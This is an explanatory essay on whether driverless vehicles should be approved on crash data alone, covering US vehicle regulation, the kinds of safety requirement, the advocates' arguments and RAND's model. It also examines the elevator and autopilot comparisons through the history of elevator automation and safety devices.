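# Should safety data alone decide whether driverless vehicles are approved? The argument and its elevator and autopilot precedents

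## How vehicles are approved and what licensing on data alone would mean

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that do the whole driving task within set conditions, with no human expected to take over. A driverless vehicle is one that an ADS operates with no human driver or safety monitor aboard. Highly automated vehicles already work as taxis in Atlanta, Austin, Las Vegas, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). Some developers and commentators argue that a government should license a driverless vehicle once data show that it crashes less than human drivers do, whatever its design. How big a change that would be depends on the country and, within the United States, on the state.

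### Driver assistance and automated driving

Engineers usually describe driving automation with a scale from 0 to 5 published by the standards body SAE International. A Level 2 car can stay centered in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead at the same time, but the human driver must supervise throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, and the human must take over when it leaves them. A Level 4 vehicle needs no human within its operating conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather and places its makers designed it for. A Level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere, but nobody has deployed one.

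Systems up to Level 2 are driver assistance, and the human is still the driver. By the definition above, an ADS starts at Level 4, although SAE also applies the term to Level 3. The difference matters for evidence as well as for law, because a crash rate for Level 2 cars measures a human and a machine working together and is little guide to how the machine would do alone. The Congressional Research Service cites studies in which drivers stopped paying attention or relied on the system too much.

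### The car and its driver

Governments have traditionally approved vehicles and drivers separately. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes the older arrangement as hardware tests for the vehicle and licensing for the human. Carmakers don't have to prove that a car will stop for a child in the road, because that is the driver's job and the state has examined the driver. An automated driving system (ADS) is both equipment and driver. Unlike earlier vehicles and human drivers, it can also change across a whole fleet when the manufacturer sends new software, and the initial approval then applies to a version that is no longer in use.

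Vehicles are approved under two main systems. Under type approval, used in Europe and elsewhere, an authority must approve a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it. The United States uses self-certification, in which the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), checks afterwards. A type-approval authority therefore has an obvious opportunity to demand evidence about an ADS before the vehicle is sold, while NHTSA mostly does not. Most Level 4 vehicles so far comply with the existing standards because they have kept their steering wheels and pedals. A manufacturer that fits an ADS to an ordinary car can certify the car itself and needs no federal permission for the ADS to drive it.

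A vehicle without pedals does need permission, which NHTSA grants as an exemption. A manufacturer can petition the agency to exempt up to 2,500 non-complying vehicles a year, and the robotaxi company Zoox used this route to put its purpose-built vehicles into commercial service in 2026. A separate exemption, for imported vehicles in noncommercial use, covered 347 automated vehicles between 2016 and 2024, and NHTSA has since opened it to American-built vehicles. Oddly, federal scrutiny before deployment depends on whether a vehicle has controls nobody will use, and hardly at all on how well it drives.

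NHTSA has more power once vehicles are on the road. It can investigate a suspected defect, which generally takes 4 to 18 months, and require a recall if it finds an unreasonable safety risk, even if the vehicle meets every standard. Since 2021 it has also ordered companies to report crashes in which an ADS was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

The states hold the other half. They license drivers, register vehicles, write and enforce traffic law, and set the rules on insurance and liability. They may not set their own vehicle standards where a federal standard already covers the same aspect of performance, unless the two are identical. By February 2026, 43 states had passed some law on automated vehicles, and these laws differ a great deal. Ahsan and colleagues reviewed nine states and the District of Columbia and found three main patterns as of January 2026:

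- Georgia and North Carolina asked only for what any vehicle needs, roughly registration, insurance and compliance with existing law.
- Arizona and Washington also wanted a plan for dealing with the police, a formal self-certification and reports after deployment.
- California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District of Columbia required a permit or authorisation before operation, though the content varied widely. The District still insisted on a human safety driver, while Texas, whose requirement dates only from September 2025, kept its conditions brief.

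Georgia did not require any public authority to judge a driverless vehicle's driving before it began operating, while California required two agencies to approve the vehicle before it could carry passengers.

Federal policy has kept this division. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) summarises a national strategy that the Department of Transportation released in September 2026. The department reaffirmed that NHTSA regulates vehicles and the states regulate licensing and traffic, but said that a traffic violation by an automated vehicle may also be evidence of a safety defect. This is a significant concession, because running a red light, once attributed to the driver, may now indicate a defect in the vehicle.

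In January 2025 NHTSA proposed AV STEP, a voluntary federal programme that would look at the driving itself. Companies would accept outside assessment and extra reporting, and could get exemptions in return. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on June 26, 2026. According to *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the agency expected few companies to take part. Industry groups had complained about the reporting burden, while the National Safety Council had wanted the programme to be mandatory. NHTSA is now in the early stages of developing tests of driving competence.

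### Four kinds of requirement

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese sorts regulations by whether they require an action (a "means") or a result (an "end"), and by whether they target one cause of harm ("micro") or the harm as a whole ("macro"). Combining these distinctions gives four kinds of regulation. Braking is a convenient example because American law already regulates it in detail.

| Requirement | Applied to braking | Coglianese's category |
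| --- | --- | --- |
| Design rule | The car has a brake pedal | Micro-means |
| Performance standard | The car stops within 70 metres from 100 km/h | Micro-ends |
| Proof from the safety record | Cars of this type seldom hit things they should have stopped for | Macro-ends |
| Rule about safety management | The maker has worked out how braking could go wrong and acts on the answer | Macro-means |

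The American brake regulation, the eCFR's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*, contains both design rules and performance standards. As of August 2026, its best-known design rule, which an inspector can check by looking, was that a foot control must activate the service brakes, meaning the ordinary brakes as opposed to the parking brake.

The performance standard takes longer to state. The test car brakes from 100 km/h on a dry, nearly level surface of specified grip, with its brakes between 65 and 100 °C at the start. The tester makes six stops, and at least one must end within 70 metres. For a car that cannot reach 100 km/h, the limit comes from a formula:

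S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

Here S is the stopping distance in metres and V is the speed in km/h. The first term is the distance the car covers in about a third of a second, which allows for the time before the brakes take full hold. The second term grows with the square of the speed, as stopping distance does under steady braking. At 100 km/h the formula gives 10 + 60, the same 70 metres.

Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004), in *Performance-Based Regulation*, define a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and leaves the firm to choose how to achieve it. The firm can then look for the cheapest method, and the rule can still apply when the technology changes. In practice, performance standards are hard to separate from rules that prescribe a method. The Mercatus Center, a policy research group, cites a court's 1988 example that a rule requiring the driver to be able to see in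 the dark is not very different from a rule requiring the car to have lights. Similarly, the brake regulation sets a performance test, but it measures stopping distance from the point at which someone applies force to the brake control, which assumes a human driver pressing a pedal.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed ending the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the required stopping distances the same (*Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). The law firm Crowell & Moring explains that stopping distance would be measured from when the automated driving system transmits its electronic command to brake, and that the command would have to come from a system on board. The firm also points out that a pedal within a passenger's reach could be a hazard. The change was still a proposal in September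 2026.

Even the revised test would leave out the most important check for a driverless vehicle. According to an article in Automotive Testing Technology International, the standard checks whether the vehicle can stop once a command goes out, but not whether the software gave the command at the right time. For human drivers, the driving test covered that timing.

A performance standard also depends on accurate measurement. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. Coglianese, in *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, concludes that such standards work only where regulators can be sure how firms perform. The maker of an ADS could likewise tune its software to a fixed, published test.

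**Proof from the safety record.** Here the regulator ignores both the pedal and the 70 metres and looks at crashes, injuries and deaths per mile in real driving. If the vehicles brake too late, that should show up in the collision rate. Coglianese's nearest category is the general duty not to cause harm, which a firm is penalised for breaching after the harm occurs. Licensing on the record moves the judgement earlier, since the regulator uses past harm, or the lack of it, to predict how safe the vehicles will be once approved.

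Licensing on safety data alone is attractive because it measures something very close to what people care about. Coglianese and colleagues note that a rule that states a broad goal, such as preventing injuries from airplane crashes, leaves firms far more freedom than one that requires enough engine power to climb quickly. They also cite the economist Kip Viscusi, who called a workplace standard based directly on injuries or deaths "the extreme case" of a performance standard. The drawback, they say, is that regulators can measure frequent events, such as smokestack emissions, but have to predict rare and catastrophic ones. A large fleet has minor collisions often enough to count them, but deaths are much rarer, and a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances may not show up in the data until it kills someone.

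A regulator can instead set **rules about safety management**, which require the maker to analyse its own hazards, plan how to control them, and keep evidence that it follows the plan. For braking, the maker would list the ways the vehicle could fail to stop (a worn actuator, a pedestrian the sensors miss, a software update that delays the command) and show what it has done about each. Food-safety law already requires this of food processors. For automated vehicles, the best-known version of this approach is the safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

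Coglianese and Lazer find in *Management-Based Regulation* that the approach can work where firms differ from one another and regulators have trouble monitoring results. This fits driverless vehicles fairly well, because their makers use different sensors and software and the worst results are rare. However, the regulator must get involved at several stages of a firm's work and judge "good management", which is ambiguous. A firm can also make an unsafe car even if its paperwork is excellent.

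### Data-only licensing

Data-only licensing is the view that a good enough measured safety record should be both necessary and sufficient for approval. Its force lies in two claims:

1. A good record is sufficient. Once the record passes the threshold, the authority should approve the vehicle.
2. Nothing else is necessary. The authority should not also demand a pedal, a passed braking test, or a file on how the maker manages safety.

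The second claim follows from the first, but it is worth stating because many people would agree that a vehicle with an excellent record deserves a licence and still want to see it stop for a school bus. Those people do not hold the data-only view. The word "necessary" in the definition also means that a maker cannot get approval without a record, however good the design looks.

The authority approves the ADS if r < kh, where r is the ADS's crash rate per mile, h is the human benchmark (the crash rate of human drivers, matched for place, road type and severity), and k sets how strict the threshold is. If k = 1, the ADS must crash less often than human drivers; if k = 0.5, it must crash less than half as often. Even under a data-only regime, someone has to choose k, decide which crashes count, and say how sure the authority must be that the true rate is below the threshold. These choices are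 partly about values.

A much weaker claim is that safety data should count heavily. On that view, a strong record can outweigh doubts about an unfamiliar design, and a bad record can disqualify a vehicle that passes every test, but the regulator may still impose other requirements. People can easily mistake support for this claim for support for the stronger one, that data alone should decide. For example, a mandatory brake pedal is hard to defend in a car with no driver, but that doesn't show that a regulator should also drop stopping-distance requirements. NHTSA's proposal removes the pedal requirement and keeps the stopping distances.

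The definition of data also matters. In the strict version, data means the safety record, measured as crashes per mile on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Even this record has limitations. The Congressional Research Service points out that companies update their software often, so earlier miles may have been driven by a different system, and that they operate in limited areas, which complicates comparison with drivers in general.

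Developers may also offer simulation results, which can cover millions of dangerous situations without hurting anybody. But these results are predictions, and their value depends on how accurate the simulator is. Somebody would therefore have to approve the simulator before a licence could be based on its results. Coglianese and colleagues observe that having to approve a firm's computer model can bring back the detailed prescription that performance standards were supposed to remove. Test-track results are direct measurements, but only of scenarios that someone picked in advance, so requiring them amounts to setting a performance standard.

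That leaves supervised driving in real traffic on public roads, with a human aboard who can intervene. The crash count leaves out collisions that the human prevented, so it makes the vehicle look safer than it is unless the company also reports the interventions and works out what would have happened without them. A data-only regime would struggle to do without this kind of evidence at first, because a vehicle cannot build up a driverless record until somebody has allowed it to drive without a driver.

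## The argument for licensing on data, as its advocates make it

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made this argument to investors on April 23, 2024. Tesla had just reported a 55% fall in quarterly profit, according to Michigan Public's *Tesla profits have plummeted. Elon Musk remains all-in on robotaxis* (2024), and Musk was presenting driverless taxis as the company's future. He was answering an investor who had asked how Tesla expected to get approval for unsupervised driving in the United States, and how safe the cars would have to be compared with human drivers.

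According to Rev's transcript, *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call*, Musk said that if a statistically significant amount of data showed conclusively that the autonomous car had half the accident rate of a human-driven one, that would be "difficult to ignore because at that point, stopping autonomy means killing people". He predicted no significant regulatory barriers, "provided there is conclusive data that the autonomous car is safer". He then said that elevator operators used to get tired or drunk or make mistakes, and that people now press a button and don't think about it.

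Musk sets different thresholds in his two statements about data. A car that crashed 30% less often than people would be "safer" but would fall short of "half the accident rate". He doesn't say which accidents count. "Difficult to ignore" is a forecast of what regulators will do, which is easier to defend than a claim about what the law should make them do. With his remark about killing people, Musk goes beyond the forecast and argues for what regulators should do.

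At the time, Tesla itself looked at more than the crash rate when deciding whether to release a new version. On the same call, Ashok Elluswamy, who led the company's driving software, said engineers replayed each version through millions of recorded clips of critical moments and ran it in simulation. Test drivers then tried it in several cities, and about 2,000 employees got it before customers did. A regulator who looked only at the crash rate would ignore most of the evidence Tesla used.

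### Elevators and aircraft autopilots

Musk had been using the elevator comparison for nine years. At a 2015 conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia, he said that self-driving cars would become normal, as elevators did once "some simple circuitry" replaced the operator. In a separate part of that conversation, which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Describes the Future of Self-Driving Cars* (2015) reproduces, he expected regulators to take another two or three years to approve a car after it was definitely safer than a person, because they would want statistical proof that it was much safer.

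Musk proposed supplying the proof through "shadow mode", in which a human drives while the software runs without controlling anything, and the developer records what it would have done. The developer then counts the crashes the software would have caused or avoided across a large fleet and takes the result to the regulator. This is an inexpensive way to gather evidence, but it doesn't produce a safety record in the strict sense, because the other road users in the recording are reacting to the human. When the software would have steered or braked differently, someone has to estimate what everyone else would have done next.

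Chris Urmson, who then ran the Google project that became Waymo, made the comparison the same year in an interview for Nextgov's *Why Driverless Cars Are Like Elevators* (2015). As Urmson told it, the elevator at first seemed like magic and nobody could imagine trusting their life to it, so buildings employed someone to press the button. Once people got used to the machine, they realised they didn't need the button-presser. In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, a report for American public radio, Henn (2015) said that passengers took more than 50 years to accept automatic elevators and that Google's designers were studying the lessons. Both accounts cover how nervous passengers were won over, but not who approved the automatic elevator or on what evidence.

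The autopilot comparison came a year later, in response to calls for Tesla to disable Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Musk (2016), in *Master Plan, Part Deux*, replied that this would make no more sense than disabling the autopilots in aircraft, after which Tesla had named the system. He wrote that Autopilot, used correctly, was already significantly safer than a person driving alone, and that it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it for fear of bad press or legal liability.

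That claim concerns a Level 2 system supervised by a human, and aircraft autopilots also work with pilots aboard. The comparison therefore supports keeping a useful aid switched on, but it can't show that the human can be removed. The evidence was also thin. Musk cited one death per 89 million miles on American roads and said that Autopilot would soon have driven more than twice that distance. The national rate implies about two deaths over that many miles, so one fatal crash more or fewer would change the comparison.

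Musk expected full self-driving to need far more. His post put worldwide approval at something like 6 billion miles. Tesla's fleet was then collecting just over 3 million a day, so reaching that total would have taken about five and a half years. He also expected a significant gap, varying by jurisdiction, between the software becoming far better than the average driver and regulators approving it.

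### A medical trial and the Waymo record

In 2015 and 2016, advocates were talking about data that nobody had yet. By 2025, Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 100 million miles with no one at the wheel, and advocates could cite that record.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, made the case in a *New York Times* essay in December 2025. Medical researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment is working so well that, as he put it, "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". Slotkin thought Waymo's results were of this kind and called for a rapid expansion of autonomous vehicles, given that more than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the year before. He told NHPR that month that the data showed a reduction of more than 90% in the most serious types of crash (*Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'*, 2025).

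The comparison with a drug trial is better than the elevator one because it is about evidence. But a trial usually assigns patients to treatment or placebo at random, so that the groups are alike in other ways, whereas Waymo chose where its cars would drive, and its safety comparison depends on a well-matched human benchmark. Stopping a trial early also doesn't put a drug on sale. The medicines regulator still looks at side effects and manufacturing, so even a very successful trial isn't enough for approval, as safety data would be under data-only licensing.

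Other people draw the opposite lesson from medicine. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), set Slotkin's essay beside a forthcoming book, *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. One of the book's two co-authors finds it odd that companies go on testing on public roads after deaths that would surely have halted a drug trial. Several of Schneier's readers objected that patients die in drug trials all the time, and that what matters is whether more die with the drug than without it. I think they are right about the statistics, but the co-author's procedural point survives the objection. A drug company can't skip the trial rules by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

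Kelsey Piper defended the Waymo data in January 2026, in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. The article answered David Zipper (2026), who had argued in Bloomberg that nobody yet knows whether robotaxis are safer than people. Piper put the reduction in serious crashes at 80 to 90%, but only for Waymo, since most other companies have driven too little to tell. Piper wrote that lumping them together is like judging a Boeing 737 by the record of small private planes.

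Even for Waymo, deaths were too rare to support strong conclusions. Piper instead looked at more common outcomes, such as serious injuries and airbag deployments, and inferred from them that deaths would probably be lower too. Researchers often reason this way when the outcome they care about is rare. Piper acknowledged that outside analysts would be more credible than Waymo's own researchers, and disclosed that her wife works at Google, which shares a parent company with Waymo.

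Zipper had argued that other ways of reducing road deaths might be more cost-effective. Piper replied that Waymo costs taxpayers nothing and that a city only has to refrain from banning it. This assumes that driverless vehicles may operate unless someone forbids them, as in Georgia, where the data only have to justify rejecting a proposed ban. In California, where a company must obtain permits first, the same data would have to determine what a permit should require, which Piper's article doesn't discuss.

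### What waiting costs

*Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, a critical 2026 article in The New Republic, describes the enthusiasts' case as "a straightforward moral arithmetic" in which a backlash is holding back a technology that would save tens of thousands of lives a year. The best-known attempt at this arithmetic is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. It compares allowing automated vehicles on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

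Their model, which Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, documented separately, doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the vehicles or how fast the vehicles will improve. The user supplies those assumptions, along with others about the growth of travel, the safety of ordinary cars and whether older automated vehicles can be upgraded. The model then estimates the deaths each year with and without automated vehicles. If total travel stays the same, the core of the calculation is roughly:

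lives saved in a year = M × s × (h − r)

Here M is the number of miles driven, s is the share that automated vehicles drive, and h and r are now deaths per mile for humans and for automated vehicles. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, so M × h is about 37,000. If automated vehicles are 10% safer and drive 1% of the miles, they save 37 lives a year. If they are 90% safer and drive 80% of the miles, they save about 26,600. Almost all of the benefit comes late, so an early start matters mainly if it makes those larger savings arrive sooner.

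RAND's two worked scenarios show this. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets them out as follows:

| | Early introduction | Waiting for near-perfection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles go on sale | 2020, 10% safer than humans | 2040, nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Vehicles become about 90% safer | By 2035 | Before sale |
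| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths, even though buyers adopt the better vehicles faster. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most of them, and waiting never saved more in the long term, though in some cases the totals were about equal. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that the lenient policy would save thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30.

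The result depends most on the assumption that vehicles improve by driving a lot on public roads, so that a strict threshold delays that improvement. Waiting does little harm if developers can make the vehicles very safe with small fleets. *The Enemy of Good* calls that implausible, but Waymo's record now suggests otherwise. Slotkin's figure for annual deaths and the rate of 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles that Piper cites imply that Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. Waymo had driven 127 million by September 2025, or about 0.004% of one year's total, and by Piper's account it had already cut serious crashes by 80 to 90%. It did so in selected cities, which is easier than building a car that a consumer can take anywhere. Still, if deaths have fallen about as much as serious injuries, Waymo already meets RAND's 75% threshold, and the choice between a lenient threshold and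 a strict one matters much less for Waymo than for a newcomer.

Extra travel could also undo the early gains. Ten miles in a vehicle that is 10% safer carry the same risk as nine miles with a human driver, so the benefit disappears if cheap, convenient rides lead people to travel ten miles for every nine they drove before. Piper accepts that a passenger who switches from a train to a robotaxi may also be less safe.

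Kalra told RAND that a public backlash against one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all. Kalra said the right threshold is "probably somewhere in between" slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Kalra and Groves also said there was no accepted way to tell whether a vehicle had reached either level. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was then president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said this had no influence on the work.

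### The argument in steps

Put together, these sources suggest an argument like this:

1. Human drivers kill and injure people at a rate that authorities can measure.
2. Given enough miles, crash data can show that a particular ADS does less harm per mile than human drivers in comparable conditions.
3. Each mile that this ADS drives in place of a human then prevents some harm on average, so holding it back costs lives.
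4. An authority should not hold it back unless the delay saves more lives than it costs.
5. Design rules, driving tests and reviews of the maker's safety management would not save enough further lives to justify a delay, because the record already reflects the faults they would catch.
6. Fear of a vehicle without a driver fades with use, so it doesn't justify a delay either.
7. Therefore the authority should approve the vehicle once its record passes the threshold, and should ask for nothing else.

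Steps 1 to 4 support the weaker claim that a good record should count heavily. The case for data-only licensing also needs step 5, which is true only if past miles are a good guide to future ones and dangerous faults show up in the crash count before they do serious harm. The steps do not show that a record is necessary. Showing that would require the further premise that no amount of testing or design review could establish safety without one.

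The precedents bear on different steps:

| Precedent | Speaker | What the speaker uses it to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elevators | Urmson, 2015 | Fear fades, and people then find the operator unnecessary |
| Elevators | Musk, 2015 | Operators become unnecessary and riders soon take the machine for granted |
| Elevators | Musk, 2024 | The same, but in support of a prediction that a good record will be enough for approval |
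| Aircraft autopilots | Musk, 2016 | A good record is reason enough to keep a driver aid in use |
| Trials stopped early | Slotkin, 2025 | A good enough record makes it wrong to hold back wider use |

Musk's 2024 answer relies most heavily on the elevator precedent. Everything he said about elevators concerned unreliable operators and the habits of passengers. But the comparison came straight after the prediction about regulators, so a listener could easily take it as evidence that elevators were approved because of their safety record.

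None of these advocates defends step 5 directly, and most don't hold the full data-only view. Urmson was talking about public acceptance. Piper didn't want cities to ban one company with a long record. Kalra and Groves assumed that someone could tell how safe a vehicle was, but didn't say how. Slotkin told NHPR that Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses was serious and that "we can't have these things" doing it. That is a judgement about a driving skill, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Slotkin wanted a standard somewhere between the recklessness people accept from human drivers and the perfection they want from robots.

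Musk comes closest to arguing that data alone should decide. In the 2024 answer, Musk used the word "provided" to make conclusive data a condition of approval, and named no other condition. Yet in 2015 Musk had said that there was an argument for being quite cautious about public safety, and that regulators were not then blocking any system that could replace a human driver. *Musk wants to speed approval of self-driving cars. Is now his chance?* (Lee, 2024) reports that in October 2024 Musk called for a "national approval process for autonomy" to replace separate approvals in 50 states. A national process could rely on crash data alone, or include a driving test and a review of the maker's safety management.

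## Elevators: how they lost their operators and how they were made safe

People in the driverless-car business tell a short story about elevators, and Henn told most of it on American public radio in 2015. Manufacturers had an elevator that needed no operator by 1900, but passengers stepped in, saw nobody at the controls and stepped out again. In 1945 New York's operators went on strike. 1.5 million office workers couldn't get to work, the city lost $100 million in taxes, and building owners demanded a change. The industry ran advertisements showing children and grandmothers riding alone, and it added a soothing recorded voice and a big red stop button to its elevators, after which the public accepted riding without an operator.

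In this story, elevators were ready to run without operators for half a century, and only fear kept the operators employed. Andrew Miller, who writes a newsletter on automated vehicles, used to tell this story too, until he looked into it and found it not quite true. In *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, Miller (2026) agrees that about 25 years passed between the first elevator that could run itself and the first office tower to run one without an operator, but he denies that the strike ended the delay.

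### The strike and the operators' jobs

New York's operators had struck before and gone back to work on the same elevators. In March 1936 more than 10,000 of them stayed out for two weeks, then returned to 2,500 buildings under a compromise, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *New York Strike Ends* (1936). The 1945 strike was shorter. On its fifth day the War Labor Board persuaded both sides to accept arbitration, according to the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945). The operators' union, SEIU 32BJ, says in *Our History* that the strike lasted six days and ended with a ten-year peace agreement. The union also says the 1.5 million refused both to climb the stairs and to cross the picket lines, so some may have stayed away out of sympathy.

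An owner who had just secured ten years of labour peace had one less reason to automate quickly. New York had 35,000 elevator operators in 1950 and 10,000 by 1963, according to the union's president in a 1963 news item reproduced by Realtime1960s. The strike may have persuaded some owners to automate with a delayed effect, since a building designed in 1946 might not open until 1950. But the city still had 35,000 operators five years after the strike that supposedly eliminated their jobs.

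Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, followed the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census up to 2010 and found that only elevator operators had disappeared largely because of automation. Many other occupations had vanished, mostly because people stopped wanting the service, as with boardinghouse keepers. Machines usually take over some of a job's tasks and leave the worker with the rest, and for decades this was true of elevator operators too.

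### Why the operators stayed so long

In 1900, automatic elevators were made for private houses. *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series in Elevator World by the architectural historian Lee Gray, describes an 1886 design in which the user had to hold down a button for the whole ride. An 1891 design had a button for each floor, and the car did not respond to calls from the landings while anyone was standing in it. Otis, the leading elevator company, sold a push-button model for private residences from 1898, with a brochure that showed a small girl on tiptoe at the controls.

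May (2014), in *Uplifting*, quotes a review of *Lifted*, Andreas Bernard's cultural history of the elevator, on how buttons let one person hail, direct and dismiss a vehicle without help. This is convenient at home but nearly useless in an office at nine in the morning, when dozens of people on different floors want the same car. Gray counts eight steps in a ride on the early machines, four of which were opening or closing doors by hand. The car answered one call at a time and stopped level with the floor reliably only if it travelled slowly.

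Engineers therefore kept the operator in busy buildings and automated the tasks one by one. Three Otis engineers described this process in a 1925 patent, which Elevator World reproduces in part. At first the operator controlled starting, stopping, direction and the rate of acceleration and deceleration. Machinery took over acceleration and deceleration, then aligning the car with the floor, and then timing the start of each slowdown. In May 1925 the same engineers applied to patent a system with no operator, which is probably when Miller's 25 years begin. Under "collective control", as the trade called it, the system stored every call, the car picked up everyone going its way, and several cars could share the calls.

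Passengers still had to work the doors. Otis fitted power doors to the version that had an operator, and Gray suggests that the doors of the time may have been too crude to run unattended. Collective control without an operator went mainly into apartment houses, where saving the operators' wages was reason enough to buy it. J. G. Morgan of Otis estimated in 1927 that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, at a cost of about $4,000 a year.

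Self-service elevators reached offices in 1950, when Otis installed its first Autotronic system in the 11-storey Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. The Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) calls this the first new office building with self-service elevators. A New Orleans tower followed a few months later and began a boom in commercial building there, after two decades in which developers had few new offices to put such a system in. Otis said that its electronic control made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. Installation cost only 2½% more, according to Time's *Goods & Services*, and the owner then saved the operators' wages every year.

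Even at Otis, construction supervisor Joshua Shirley thought operatorless cars were "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. His objection concerned crowds, not safety. In 1950 he applied for a patent on a closed-circuit television system that would move the operators to a console in the lobby.

Public fear mattered mostly after the automatic elevator was ready. In 1954, *The New Yorker* reported on a ride in a talking elevator in Manhattan and found the public still "leery" of self-service, according to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. Most elevators going into big new buildings were automatic by then, but operators kept running them until the owner decided that the tenants were confident enough to press the buttons themselves. These operators were a little like the safety drivers in a test fleet.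 The owner removed them based on a guess about the tenants' confidence, and nobody seems to have set a number of trips that the elevator had to complete first.

### What took over from the operator's judgement

An elevator attendant makes up for what the machine can't do. A committee of the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia body that promoted engineering, made this point in 1902 after examining Otis's home elevator. With an attendant aboard, it wrote, "a great deal can be left to the discretion of the operator", but a machine for untrained people had to handle every combination of events by itself. Engineers solved this problem with separate devices, most of which stop the car in response to one fault.

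Elisha Otis demonstrated the best known of these, the safety brake, in New York in 1854. While the hoisting rope carried the weight of the platform, its tension held back a spring. If the rope broke, the spring pushed metal catches into toothed racks beside the platform, and the platform stopped. The brake worked even if nobody noticed that the rope had broken.

Otis's safety brake did not always work. In December 1859 he advertised that "not a single" accident had happened to one of his improved safety elevators. Gray's *A Brief History of Lift Safety Devices 1835-1935* describes an accident in February 1861 at a New York factory, where someone had replaced the rope on an Otis elevator without securing it properly. The loaded car fell from the fifth floor, the brake caught it only at the second, and the jolt killed an employee. Otis found that the frame had bent and blocked the spring. Another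 inventor, Albert Betteley, had already identified a different weakness. A broken rope can drag on something as it runs out, which keeps enough tension on the catches to stop them from engaging until the car is falling too fast for them to hold it.

Otis's son Charles patented a remedy in 1865. A governor, a device with weighted balls that swing outward as it spins, turned as the car moved and applied a brake if the car went faster than a set speed, whatever the cause. By 1897 Charles Pratt had put spring-loaded clamps under the car, which gripped the steel guide rails when the governor released them.

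Interlocks keep an elevator from moving while a door is open. In Betteley's 1859 version, an open car door made a clamp seize the control rope, so nobody could start the car. Elevator World explains that in the push-button elevator John Ihlder designed for Otis in 1897, an open door broke an electrical circuit, and the car could not move until someone closed the door. A snapped wire in such a circuit also keeps the car from moving, which engineers call failing safe. But if a contact jammed shut, the car could move with the door open, so somebody still has to check the contacts.

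Power doors could close on a passenger, a danger that operators had previously prevented. In 1931 two Westinghouse engineers patented a light beam across the entrance, with a photocell to detect anyone who interrupted it. The door would not close until the entrance was clear, and it reopened if somebody stepped in while it was closing.

Automatic levelling stopped the car flush with the floor, a task that had depended on the operator's skill. Near a landing, a slow auxiliary motor took over from the main one. If the car overshot, the controller reversed it and inched it back before anyone could trip on the step. In the 1925 Otis system, the auxiliary motor also served as a reserve if the main motor failed.

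Group control, which decides which car answers which call, mostly affects service rather than safety. When it goes wrong, people wait longer, but the brake, the governor and the interlocks don't depend on it. Even here, some of the operator's judgement was awkward to replace. An operator with a full car drove past the next landing. For automatic cars, the engineer Charles Lerch proposed in 1953 a floor of sprung panels with a switch under each. The car would ignore further calls once passengers were standing on most of the panels.

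After an automatic stop, someone has to get the passengers out. The Park Row Building in New York had telephones in its elevator cars by 1899 so that operators could report trouble to the building's engineer. The equipment in the Westinghouse cars of 1954 only had to stop the car and call a person. A recording told passengers that a protective device had stopped the car and that they should press the alarm bell.

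### How authorities approve elevators

American cities began to regulate elevators between 1911 and 1914, starting with San Francisco, Boston and New York. According to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights*, the drafters of these local codes relied mainly on field experience, anecdotes and accident reports. Elevator World's *California's Elevator Safety Orders, 1915-1918* describes how California published tentative standards in 1916, held public hearings and issued official orders that October, then repeated the process before a second edition in April 1918.

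ASME published a national elevator code in 1921. Engineers know it as A17, a name that dates from the second edition in 1925. According to Elevator World's *The American Safety Code for Elevators and Escalators, Part 1*, no member of the ASME committee in charge had a direct connection with the elevator industry, but 24 of the 55 people who helped the committee did. Insurance companies, which had an interest in how often elevators hurt people, also took part.

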